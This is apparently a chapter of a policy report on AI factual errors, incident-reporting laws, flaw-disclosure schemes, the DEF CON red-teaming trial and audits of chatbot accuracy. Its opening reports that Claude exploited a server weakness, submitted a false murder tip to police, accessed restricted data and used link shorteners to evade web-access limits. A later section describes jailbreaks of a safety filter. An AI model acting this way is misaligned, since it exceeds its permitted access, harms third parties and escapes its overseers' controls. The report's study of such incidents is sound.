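Anthropic published a further report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, on 9 October 2026. It covers cases in which Claude exploited a basic software weakness to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed restricted data, or used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web access. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. It left out the names of the organisations involved and some details of each case, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

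One of the organisations was the Philadelphia Police Department. On 18 July, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a form on the department's website for unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. The police then found the tip in the website's records, where it was marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

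The police took the matter more seriously than Anthropic's word "minimal" suggests. Fortune reports their point that unsolved cases involve grieving families, and *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) says they complained that the company had not told them for months. Anyone designing a reporting deadline needs to know how much of the 81 days Anthropic spent finding the tip and how much it spent deciding what to do about it. A deadline that starts when the company discovers an error does nothing about slow discovery, but one that starts when the error occurs would penalise a company for failing to report something it did not yet know about.

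The false tip is an unusual factual failure because Claude sent it to a third party on its own initiative, instead of giving a wrong answer to a user. Most factual failures are far less dramatic, and developers have little reason to write a report about each one. None of the OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta or xAI policies described above provides for a public list of individual factual errors. OpenAI's page of CVE identifiers has the right form for such a list, but it covers only security vulnerabilities.

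### The fake article under the reporting laws

The law could require developers to report errors that they do not publish voluntarily. Two articles of the EU's AI Act create such duties. Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems, mostly those meant for sensitive uses such as hiring or for regulated products. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and a voluntary code of practice gives the details. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover frontier models, those trained with the most computing power.

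| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Who receives the report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National authorities | Original start date 2 August 2026; in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, to as late as December 2027 for sensitive uses and August 2028 for regulated products |
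| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Under the code, 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Duties began on 2 August 2025; the Commission's power to fine developers began a year later |
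| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | "Critical safety incidents", described below | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Took effect on 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Incidents defined much as in California | 72 hours | A state oversight office | Signed in December 2025; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

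In the original example, nobody relies on the fake article, so none of these laws requires a report. They require one only when there is serious harm or a severe loss of security or control. A developer could find thousands of invented medical citations in its own tests without having to notify anyone.

If a pharmacist relies on a chatbot's false citation and a patient becomes seriously ill, the harm could count under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which includes harm that an AI system causes indirectly. But Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and a general chatbot is not normally one. It could become one if its provider intended it for a purpose on the Act's list, such as deciding which emergency patients to treat first.

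A drug-interaction checker sold as a medical device might be high-risk, but Article 73 would not require a report of the patient's illness. For medical devices, it requires reports only of breaches of fundamental-rights law, while physical injuries are reported through the separate system for devices. The postponement of the high-risk rules therefore makes little difference to this example.

Article 55 is the best fit. If the chatbot runs on a model above the computing threshold, the model's developer must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Under the code, signatories have 15 days to report after learning that their model was involved in serious harm to someone's health, or 10 days if the patient dies. They must then send updates while the problem continues and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Meta declined to sign the code, but the Act's reporting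 duty applies whether or not a developer signs.

The developer would have to learn of the case before reporting it, but the pharmacist may not remember which chatbot supplied the citation, and the hospital may record the case as an ordinary medication error. Even a prompt report would go to the AI Office, not the public, so another pharmacist given the same citation would get no warning.

California's law would not apply, even if the patient died. Under that law, a critical safety incident occurs when someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, causing death or injury; a developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is hurt; a "catastrophic risk" causes harm; or a model deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

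The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. Bad medical citations are not on the list, so even a fake article that harmed 51 patients would probably not qualify. The false tip in Philadelphia also seems to fall outside the law because it injured nobody and posed no catastrophic risk. xAI (2025) states that its safety framework complies with the California law, but this does not show how the company handles false answers.

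California's reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary containing only anonymised, aggregated information. New York will require reports within 72 hours, sooner than California, but its law would not cover the fake article either, for much the same reasons.

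## Trials and designs of a reporting system for AI flaws

Since 2024, a group of researchers has worked on a reporting system that might put the fake article on a public list, which neither the developers' policies nor the reporting laws would do. They published a design, tried parts of it at a hacking conference, and then built an online form. Several people worked on more than one of these, including Avijit Ghosh of the AI company Hugging Face, who helped write the design, the main account of the trial and the paper about the form. Most of the evidence on how well the idea works therefore comes from people who support it.

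### When an error becomes a flaw

Cattell and colleagues base their design, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, on the premise that a single expected error is not yet a flaw. To establish a flaw, someone has to collect a fair sample of answers, not just the bad ones, and compare the results with what the developer promised.

The amount of evidence needed to establish a flaw depends on the error. Some outputs are so bad that a developer would treat a single one as a flaw, while other problems become visible only in a very large set of answers. Cattell and colleagues would decide case by case which kind a given error is. A false accusation of murder might count as a flaw after one occurrence, but an invented journal article probably would not, unless the developer had promised that its model never invents references.

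*The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards* (McGregor, Anoke and Judd, 2024) gives a practical reason not to count each failure separately. A widely used model that correctly refuses 99 per cent of requests for toxic content will still produce billions of toxic outputs. If each prompt that produced one counted as a vulnerability, the developer might have to disclose billions of them, even if they all had the same cause. A registry with one entry for each false answer would have the same problem.

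### From the model card to the retest

The process begins with the model card, which has to cover the whole product, including any filters around the model. The card states the product's purpose, with measurable claims where possible. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a program that detects malicious files. Its developer might claim that it wrongly flags at most 0.1 per cent of harmless files and misses at most 10 per cent of malicious ones. A single missed file would not be a flaw because the claim allows for some misses, but a miss rate of 30 per cent would be. The card also lists known problems that the developer can't or won't fix within a year.

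A developer could promise in a chatbot's card that at least 99 per cent of the articles the chatbot cites exist. Developers have an obvious reason to avoid such promises. As a partial remedy, Cattell and colleagues propose that if enough people use a general-purpose model for something, the card's scope should include that use, even if the developer never planned for it. They suggest setting the threshold as a share of users or a number of deployments, but give no figure. Questions about drug interactions might well pass such a threshold on a popular chatbot.

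The finder then submits sample prompts and outputs, and explains how they contradict the card. One sample is enough to file a report, though rarely enough to prove a systematic error. The developer checks whether the samples support the claim and decides whether the behaviour contradicts the card. It can reject the report, ask for more data, or argue that the finder chose unrepresentative samples.

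If the developer rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel. If the developer claims that a fairer sample would show no problem, the panel can ask for the supporting data and examine confidential material without sharing it with the finder. The panel can also recommend publishing a harmful problem that is outside the card's scope. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a large departure from the way vendors number their own vulnerabilities.

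They expect most disputes to end before reaching the panel, as most security disputes do. This may be optimistic for factual errors, which are harder to demonstrate than attacks.

Once a report is accepted, the developer adds its samples to the developer's own tests and reruns them on later versions. Sven Cattell later explained in AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* that the paper does not discuss the process's drawbacks, mostly because nobody had tested it.

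### Two days at DEF CON

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a test held in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. The 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and in WildGuard, a second model that filtered harmful requests and answers. Staff from the Allen Institute and from UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, acted as the vendor and judged the reports.

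The organisers wrote a model card with claims that no model could fully meet. Participants won money if they showed that the card needed to change. Over two days they submitted 200 reports and received $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

According to the *Rubric* published by AI Village, the volunteer group behind the event, the judges mainly asked whether a report showed a violation of the card, whether a published test already covered the behaviour, and whether the evidence was sound. To show that their evidence was sound, participants had to explain how they had chosen the prompts, what they had done to them, and how many they had tried.

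Many participants instead sent in single prompts that got past the filter, as they might in a security contest. According to AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*, this is easy with any system that behaves unpredictably. If the system responds properly 99 per cent of the time, it takes only 100 attempts on average to find a failure.

After half a day, the judges raised the main prize, for evidence that the card needed to change, from $50 to $500. They also added a $50 prize for a single prompt that produced a violation. They went back through all the reports and paid more than 20 prizes, mostly for jailbreaks. People could produce jailbreaks in bulk, so the judges then stopped accepting them for the $50 prize.

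One participant, whom McGregor and colleagues call the "security engineer", started by submitting single jailbreaks and was annoyed when the judges rejected them. The engineer kept going because of the $50 prizes, but was annoyed again when the rules on jailbreaks changed. After several conversations with the judges, the engineer produced evidence of systematic failures and won two $500 prizes and a $1,000 bonus. In total, the engineer earned $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid out. McGregor and colleagues conclude that vendors should give single examples some recognition, but limit it.

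### The work of judging 200 reports

The judges sent most reports back at the first stage because the flaw seemed insignificant. Most often, the participant had given one example of a known kind of failure without showing that it was systematic. To save time, the judges began with quick checks and gave a full review only to reports that passed them. McGregor and colleagues compare each full review to a small scientific peer review. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the judges worked nonstop through the weekend and assessed every report by hand.

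The software recorded every prompt and output, so participants could not hide the good answers and submit only the bad ones. Even so, spot checks found several reports whose arguments didn't match their data. The software also gave participants no way to label each output as safe or unsafe, which McGregor and colleagues consider the most valuable feature to add. A registry of factual errors would need something similar, because somebody has to mark every answer in a test as true or false. Automatic scoring at DEF CON caused more confusion than it removed.

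The judges also found a mistake in the setup. WildGuard was supposed to guarantee a refusal when it detected a harmful request, but the organisers had configured it to send the request back to OLMo with added instructions to refuse. Many reports therefore reflected how the organisers had connected the two models. A company that builds a chatbot from several components could similarly struggle to work out which one caused a false answer.

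Some reports needed specialist knowledge, so the panel consulted legal experts and had to find out whether particular chemical formulas were dangerous or illegal. On the second day, the organisers required reports in English because the judges had struggled with outputs in languages such as Japanese and Korean. A developer with customers around the world could hardly impose the same rule. McGregor and colleagues also think the reports were easier to judge than those a general audience would send, because the hackers had similar backgrounds.

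They suggest that a developer who can't judge reports about a particular use should say the model is not meant for that use and train it to refuse. For medicine or law, the developer would have to hire specialists or give up a use that many people value.

The judges and volunteers effectively ran a help desk, and McGregor and colleagues say the event would have failed without this personal help. For an online version, they recommend clearer instructions, a reputation system to filter out unreliable reporters, and a public display of successful reports as examples. They also want accepted reports to go into a public database like the National Vulnerability Database, which would be a registry in practice.

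### The report about invented laws

Colin Shea-Blymyer, who won the prize for best single report, tested OLMo's legal advice. According to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, Shea-Blymyer first tried to get the model to agree with common misunderstandings of the law. This worked well, but checking each answer required close reading.

Shea-Blymyer then asked about laws that did not exist, in one prompt posing as a lawyer with a case about food trucks who wanted a summary of Nevada's "AI Sanitation Bill". OLMo gave the bill a number, H.B. 535, and described its aims. Any summary of a nonexistent bill had to be invented, so people could recognise the failure without legal training.

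The first version of the report contained eight prompts, with statistics on how often each one worked. The judges liked it but wanted 20. Shea-Blymyer added 12 prompts about other imaginary legal documents and won.

The organisers added a warning to the model card that the model might accidentally give professional advice and was no substitute for a qualified professional, but they reported no change to the model itself. McGregor and colleagues expect the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard to benefit from the reports, but they give no results from a retest. They also mention that the Allen Institute had already ruled out legal advice in other documents, which the participants had not seen. The main achievement was therefore to put an existing warning where more people might find it.

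McGregor and colleagues say that the new warning makes responsible users much less likely to repeat two well-known incidents in which lawyers filed court papers citing cases invented by ChatGPT and Google's Bard, but they did not measure this effect. A lawyer would have to find the model card, read it and act on it. A lawyer using a product built on OLMo might not know which model it contained. The warning is more likely to help a company choosing a model for a legal product.

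The false premise in the prompts also matters. The model accepted a user's claim that an imaginary law existed, whereas the tester in the running example asked an ordinary question and got a fake article in reply. A model could be bad at noticing imaginary laws but fairly reliable when asked to find real ones. A registry entry based on Shea-Blymyer's report would need to record that the user mentioned the imaginary document first.

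### Where the trial falls short

The trial gives good evidence that people used to finding single vulnerabilities can learn to write statistical reports in two days, at least with help. It also shows that a willing developer can change its documentation almost immediately. But the Allen Institute was unusually willing. It offered an open model, helped plan the event and agreed in advance that people should be paid for finding faults in the card. A company with a commercial product would have more to lose from each accepted report.

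Two days is also too short to find out whether a developer repairs a model, whether the flaw later returns, or whether users heed the new warning. The trial provides little evidence about ordinary factual errors, since the vast majority of reports concerned the filter for harmful content.

The independent panel, perhaps the most important part of the design, remained largely untested. Cattell and colleagues had planned for outside experts to settle disputes between participants and the vendor, but AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* directed appeals to the event's organisers. McGregor and colleagues describe volunteers who took the participants' side and helped them improve their reports, but no appeal that overturned a decision. Longpre and colleagues later wrote that an independent panel had mediated disputes at the event. Even if it did, there is no published ruling to show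 how well it worked.

In AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3*, the organisers looked back more critically. They acknowledged that the format of the findings made them hard for vendors to use at scale. They had also assumed that the tests behind the model card were accurate, but then found that faulty tests could give false assurance. This is a serious problem for a process that judges flaws against the card. If a developer measures how often its model invents references by asking easy questions about famous papers, it may promise a low error rate in good faith and still mislead a pharmacist who asks about obscure ones. The organisers planned a third event in which participants would look for mistakes in the tests.

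### A standard report and a coordination centre

The next proposal, by 34 authors in 2025, dealt with flaws that affect more than one company. Two of them, Longpre and Appel, summarised it in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. They argue that a flaw in one model is often present in similar ones, but that researchers who find it may tell only one developer, or nobody. *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, includes hallucinations among the flaws that people should be able to report.

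The proposal includes a standard report form covering the system, the time, the flaw, how to reproduce it and which policy it violates. Tags help recipients decide what to deal with first. If the flaw is in a model's outputs, the reporter should also say how often relevant prompts produce the bad output. A report on the fake article would include the 5 per cent failure rate.

Reports would go to a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass them to everyone who might need to act, such as data suppliers, model developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how recipients could subscribe to tags. Meta, for example, could receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3", one of its models, and an agency could follow reports about cybersecurity. The centre would release reports to the public after a delay. For sensitive flaws, it would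 set the length of the delay and consider requests to extend it.

Stanford HAI calls the centre "a sort of public clearinghouse" of known flaws and what developers have done about them, which is close to a public registry. In April 2025, the team was discussing a pilot with possible partners.

For the fake article, the centre might be most useful for reaching companies that use ExampleChat in their own products. The maker of a pharmacy app may have no other way of learning that the underlying model produces fake references. Rival developers would have less use for the report because their models may never cite that article, but they could try the same six wordings to see what fake references their own models produce. Delaying publication would do little good, since there is no attack to prevent.

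Longpre and Appel also want developers to promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules. A developer's terms of service may forbid automated data collection, so a tester who used a script to run the same questions 60 times could breach them. If a registry required failure rates without such a promise, people would have to take a legal risk to report an error.

### FLARE-AI

In July 2026, some of the same researchers released FLARE-AI, an online form for reporting a flaw in any general-purpose AI system. In the survey that led to it, Longpre and colleagues found that three of the 12 reporting systems accepted anonymous reports, nine provided a route to public disclosure, and eight shared or coordinated reports with other organisations. OpenAI's security form had the fewest fields, with 7, and a form run by the US research organisation MITRE had the most, with 53. Only two systems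 asked whether the reporter had already made the problem public, which recipients consider important when deciding what is urgent.

The survey compared forms and stated policies. It did not measure how many reports each system receives, how quickly anyone answers them, or how many lead to a fix.

Between June and August 2025, the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, most of them in North America or Europe. The experts included 14 academic researchers and 9 people from AI developers. People who file reports wanted a short form, while people who receive them wanted more detail. As a compromise, the form has up to 30 fields, of which six are required, and later questions depend on earlier answers.

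The first version had a single scale for the severity of harm. During the consultation, researchers pointed out that subtle misinformation may do little harm to one person but a great deal when millions of people see it. The final version therefore has separate ratings for harm to individuals and to society, which suits factual errors well.

FLARE-AI turns the answers into a file that other organisations' software can read. Reporters can download the file and send it themselves, or choose recipients from a list the system suggests. If a report names a model, for instance, the list includes its developer and relevant incident databases. The launch announcement, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026), describes the system as a demo that delivers reports to only a few organisations that have agreed to receive them.

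FLARE-AI does not keep reports centrally, so it has no public list to search and no record of whether a developer has fixed a flaw. It could supply a registry with reports in a common format, but someone else would have to run the registry.

There is still little evidence that the reporting form works. Security researchers used early versions to report flaws they had already found, and their comments led to clearer wording and an "unknown" option for people who can't identify the model. These changes made the form easier to use, but Longpre and colleagues leave to future research whether it increases the number of reports, helps recipients sort them faster or improves coordination between companies. To find out whether it reduces errors, someone would also have to track reports until the flaws are fixed and then retest the model.

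### The fake article on the form

FLARE-AI's required fields cover the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. For the earlier invented example, a tester might fill in these and some of the optional fields like this.

| Field | What the tester enters (all of it invented) | Difficulty for a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | A pseudonym; contact details left out | The developer can't ask for more evidence |
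| System | ExampleChat 4.1, public website, web search switched off | The tester may not know the exact version |
| Type of flaw | No harm so far; no obvious malicious use; no child abuse material | The answers make it a "hazard", a category that also covers far more dangerous problems |
| Description | Cites a nonexistent article on an interaction between drugs A and B | The true answer has to go here too |
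| Impact | Possible physical harm to patients | Depends on who believes the citation |
| Time | 1 March, 14:20 | The 60 runs took most of an afternoon |
| How to reproduce it (optional) | Six wordings, ten runs each | The developer may see no failure in its first ten runs |
| Statistics (optional) | 3 failures in 60 runs | Only meaningful beside an expected error rate |
| Policy violated (optional) | The card promises checkable references | Blank if the card makes no such promise |
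| Evidence (optional) | The journal's contents list and a letter from its editor | Someone has to verify the letter |
| Plans to publish (optional) | In 90 days | Pharmacists get no warning in the meantime |

The six required fields would be enough to submit the report, but a developer would struggle to judge it without the optional ones. A registry of factual errors would probably have to require at least the evidence and the number of runs, which would lengthen the form and discourage some people from reporting.

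The DEF CON judges would probably have returned this report as promising but incomplete, because they asked Shea-Blymyer for 20 different prompts and the tester has only six wordings of one question. The number of runs a report needs is a statistical matter, but it also affects who can take part. A researcher with a script can produce hundreds of answers, while a pharmacist who came across the article during a busy shift may have only one.

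The pharmacist's report could still be a useful lead. If the registry accepted it as "unconfirmed", someone with more time could run the tests. The $50 prize at DEF CON had a similar role but also attracted a flood of easy reports. The registry would therefore need to limit how many unconfirmed reports it accepts or displays.

### Who decides what is true

Longpre and colleagues do not list a field for the correct answer or the source that supports it, though some of the academics they consulted suggested asking what the model should have done as well as what it did. The right behavior is usually obvious for a security flaw, because the system should not have let the attacker in, but when the flaw is a factual error, the reporter and the developer may disagree mainly about what the correct answer is.

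The fake article is one of the easier cases to check. A catalogue search and a letter from the journal can settle whether the article exists, and neither requires an opinion about the drugs. Checking a chatbot's claim that a real article reports a dangerous interaction takes longer, because someone has to read and understand the article. If the chatbot states that the drugs are safe together without citing an article, the registry may need a pharmacologist to check the claim. Specialists may disagree, and new research may change the answer, so the entry would also have to include the date of the last check.

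Shea-Blymyer's experience at DEF CON follows the same pattern. Judging a false interpretation of the law took careful reading, but any summary of an imaginary bill was wrong. A registry that began by accepting only reports of nonexistent sources could therefore process them with less work and fewer disputes than one that accepted every kind of false statement. But it would miss many harmful errors, including the chatbot's false assurance about the two drugs.

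The panel that Cattell and colleagues propose does not entirely solve this problem, because it would compare a model's behaviour with what the developer promised in the model's card. The panel could check a promise that cited articles exist without ruling on any medical question, but to check a promise of accurate medical information, it would have to decide what is medically accurate. It will be easier to hold developers to narrow promises, but users will learn less from them about whether they can trust the answers.

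Political questions are harder still. Cattell and colleagues warn that some people will submit reports to advance an agenda, perhaps by selecting only the answers that make a model look biased. Accepting a report based on a slanted sample unfairly damages trust in the developer, while rejecting a sound report damages trust in both the developer and the panel. More data can help show whether a sample is slanted, but it can't settle a dispute in which the two sides rely on different authorities. The registry would probably have to keep such an entry marked "disputed" and show both positions.

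## Audits of how often AI products misstate facts and sources

The size of a registry would depend on how often AI products make mistakes and how many of those mistakes are alike. Outside auditors have published error rates ranging from well under 1 per cent to more than 60 per cent. The rates vary so much partly because some auditors count false statements, others count bad sources, and a few add the two together.

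### News answers and their sources

The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest international studies of news answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in 14 languages. The questions, such as "Who is the Pope?", came from real searches. A total of 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without being told which assistant had produced them.

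In the audit, 20 per cent of answers had significant accuracy problems, meaning errors that could materially mislead a reader. Copilot, for example, named Francis as the current pope and also gave the date of his death. The four assistants had similar rates, between 18 and 22 per cent.

Sourcing was worse, with significant problems in 31 per cent of answers. The rate was 72 per cent for Gemini, 24 per cent for ChatGPT and 15 per cent for each of the others. Gemini produced 483 of the 848 badly sourced answers, and without it the overall rate would have been 18 per cent. Not all 848 were attribution failures, because the journalists also counted answers that gave no source.

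Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12 per cent had significant problems with them. In an answer about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, Perplexity changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" and kept the quotation marks. It also quoted a council spokesperson as saying something the BBC could not find anywhere.

The BBC had published a similar study in February 2025, so comparing its own results from the two rounds gives some idea of what public criticism achieves. The share of answers with significant sourcing problems fell to between 10 and 15 per cent for three of the assistants but stayed at about 47 per cent for Gemini. The comparison is rough because the BBC tested paid versions of some products in the first round and free ones in the second.

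The EBU study has other weaknesses. The broadcasters asked the assistants to use their own reporting where possible, which few ordinary users would do. The graders worked for organisations that want AI companies to treat their journalism better. By the time the study came out in October, ChatGPT's default model had changed from GPT-4o to GPT-5. In July 2026, the EBU was still citing the study's finding that 45 per cent of answers had at least one significant problem when it called for enforceable accountability, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

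Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested only attribution in CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025. It asked eight AI search tools to identify the headline, publisher, date and web address of randomly chosen news articles. The tools got more than 60 per cent of the queries wrong, according to The Decoder's *Study finds AI search engines struggle with news attribution*. Tracing an article is a different task from answering a question about the news, so the error rate for everyday citations may differ.

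Missing credit is a separate problem from false attribution. Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, found that 52 per cent of answers about Canadian news linked to a Canadian source, but only 28 per cent named one in the text. When the researchers asked for the outlet's name, the models supplied one in 74 to 97 per cent of cases. A registry of false attributions would leave out most answers that lack credit.

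More recent models do much better on plain questions about the news. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026, using 150 multiple-choice questions a day written from that day's BBC reports. Of their 12,600 answers, 1,497 were wrong, or about 12 per cent. The best chatbot, Gemini 3 Flash, answered 95.6 per cent correctly.

Accuracy depended heavily on how the researchers asked. It dropped by 16 to 17 percentage points when the chatbots had to answer in their own words. When the researchers added a small false detail to the question, GPT-5 answered only 19 per cent of questions correctly, while Grok 4, the best of the four models tested this way, answered 70 per cent correctly. Average accuracy was about 10 points lower in Hindi than in the next-worst language, mostly because the chatbots failed to find the Hindi article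 and often relied on an English source instead.

### False claims already in circulation

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tests whether chatbots repeat falsehoods already spreading. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the leading chatbots repeated such falsehoods in 35 per cent of answers in August 2025, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. Euronews (2025) reports rates ranging from 10 per cent for Claude to 57 per cent for Inflection's Pi.

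The doubling of false answers is less alarming once refusals are included, because correct answers also became more common. The EBU quotes NewsGuard's finding that chatbots declined to answer 31 per cent of the time in August 2024 and never in August 2025. NewsGuard counts any answer that is neither a refusal nor false as a debunk, so the share of debunks rose from 51 to 65 per cent over that year.

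The results also change quickly. In July 2025, one month before the 35 per cent result, NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reported a false-answer rate of 20 per cent. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported a little over 28 per cent for January 2026. The January test used only ten false claims, so one claim that fooled every chatbot would have added ten points to the rate. Changes this large may reflect the choice of claims more than any change in the products.

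For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard tested six chatbots in July 2026 on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. It asked each chatbot two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

NPR also ran the questions through ordinary search engines, which most audits don't do. It counted a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines by that measure, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Someone who stopped using a chatbot because of a registry entry might therefore switch to a source that fails more often.

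Some answers were hard to grade. Meta AI presented a fake story about Ukrainian soldiers as the work of a French magazine, then warned in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation. NPR counted mixed answers like this as failures. Google objected that many "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that the questions were "rare" and unlike normal use. Both sides have a point, since NPR wanted to know how chatbots handle propaganda, and its results are limited evidence of how they handle ordinary requests, such as those for recipes.

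Microsoft and Google had changed some of the faulty results by the time NPR published. The queries that NPR reported to Microsoft no longer produced an AI summary. These changes help anyone who asks the same questions, but they don't show whether the AI products have become better at detecting propaganda.

### Right answers with the wrong sources

An AI product's answers can become more accurate while its sources support them less often. The start-up Oumi, working for the New York Times, put 4,326 questions from the SimpleQA test to Google and checked the AI Overviews. The share of correct answers rose from 85 per cent with the older Gemini 2 model to 91 per cent with Gemini 3 in February 2026. The share of correct answers that the linked pages did not confirm also rose, from 37 to 56 per cent, The Decoder reports. About half of all Gemini 3 answers were therefore correct but impossible to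 verify from their links. Google said the study had "serious holes".

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, studied sourcing on a larger scale. They ran 55,393 trending searches from the United States in March and April 2026, and 13.7 per cent of them produced an AI Overview. They split the overviews into 98,020 claims and used another AI model to compare each claim with the pages Google cited for it.

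| Result of the comparison | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| The cited pages support the claim | 89.0% |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| The cited pages conflict with each other | 1.4% |

In one contradiction, Google stated that the Artemis II mission would orbit the Moon, but according to its source, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. That is both a factual and an attribution failure. The table does not measure the rate of false statements, because a claim that no cited page mentions may still be true.

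Two people checked 100 of the AI model's verdicts and agreed with 98, but the method could still count sound claims as problems. Xu and colleagues could not read pages on social media, and if those pages supported every claim they might have supported, the share of problem claims would fall from 11 to about 5.3 per cent. Google took temperatures from a live feed, and the numbers had changed by the time the researchers saved the cited page, so correct answers looked wrong. Anyone checking a report for a registry would need a copy of the source from the day of the answer.

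Models that write longer answers from web searches may do worse. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation of several such models in which 50 to 90 per cent of responses were not fully supported by their sources. These were older systems, and "fully supported" is a strict standard.

### Invented references in scientific papers

People who use AI sometimes miss the references it invents, which then appear in scientific papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched academic databases for the titles of 111 million references. Some real references always fail to match because of typing errors or obscure journals, so the study measured how far the unmatched share had risen above its level before ChatGPT. It estimates that the four collections of papers it covered gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

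By August 2025, the share of references that were invented ranged from 0.21 per cent in biology preprints to 1.91 per cent in a collection dominated by social science and law. Zhao and colleagues followed biology preprints to publication and found that 85 per cent of the invented references remained after journal review.

The trend seems to have continued. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a study in The Lancet which found that one in 2,828 biomedical papers contained at least one fabricated reference in 2023, rising to one in 277 in early 2026. Some of these references may have come from fraudulent paper mills or deliberate manipulation rather than AI. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counted 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of a computing education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

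These rates are much lower than those from experiments in which researchers ask a model for references. Zhao and colleagues report that in such experiments between 2023 and 2025, 20 to 91 per cent of the references were invented. Authors presumably remove many fakes before they submit a paper, and many references never came from AI.

Even a check that looks simple can go badly wrong. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17 per cent of the references in a set of AI survey papers were fabricated. The true figure was about 0.14 per cent. The researchers had wrongly counted the other references as fabricated because of errors in how they extracted and classified them. A registry that accepted the first version would have listed many real papers as fakes.

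Published papers are also a poor source of registry entries because they rarely show which model made up a reference. A list of known fakes without that information could still be useful to librarians, but developers could not use it to find the fault.

### The load on a registry

A rough calculation for Google's AI Overviews suggests how many reports a registry might receive. *Google AI Overviews* (Chandler, 2026) combines Oumi's 9 per cent error rate with 5 trillion Google searches a year to estimate about 225 billion false or misleading summaries a year. That total holds only if about half of all searches produce an overview and people's searches are as hard as SimpleQA's questions. The estimate below uses the much lower share of searches that Xu and colleagues measured and an error rate one-ninetieth of Oumi's.

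| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Google searches a year | 5 trillion | Chandler's figure |
| Share that produce an AI Overview | 13.7% | Measured on trending US searches; assumed to hold for all searches |
| AI Overviews a year | 685 billion, or 1.9 billion a day | 5 trillion × 0.137 |
| Share containing a false statement | 0.1% | Assumption, deliberately low |
| False overviews a year | 685 million, or 1.9 million a day | 685 billion × 0.001 |
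| Share that someone reports | 1 in 1,000 | Assumption |
| Reports a year | 685,000, or about 1,900 a day | 685 million × 0.001 |

Even at these low rates, a registry for this one product would receive about 16 times as many reports as the 42,000 vulnerabilities that NIST's staff analysed in their record year. If each report took 20 minutes to check, the registry would need about 140 full-time staff. Google could afford that, but a charity or a university could not. If people reported one false answer in 100 instead of one in 1,000, the registry would need about 1,400 people.

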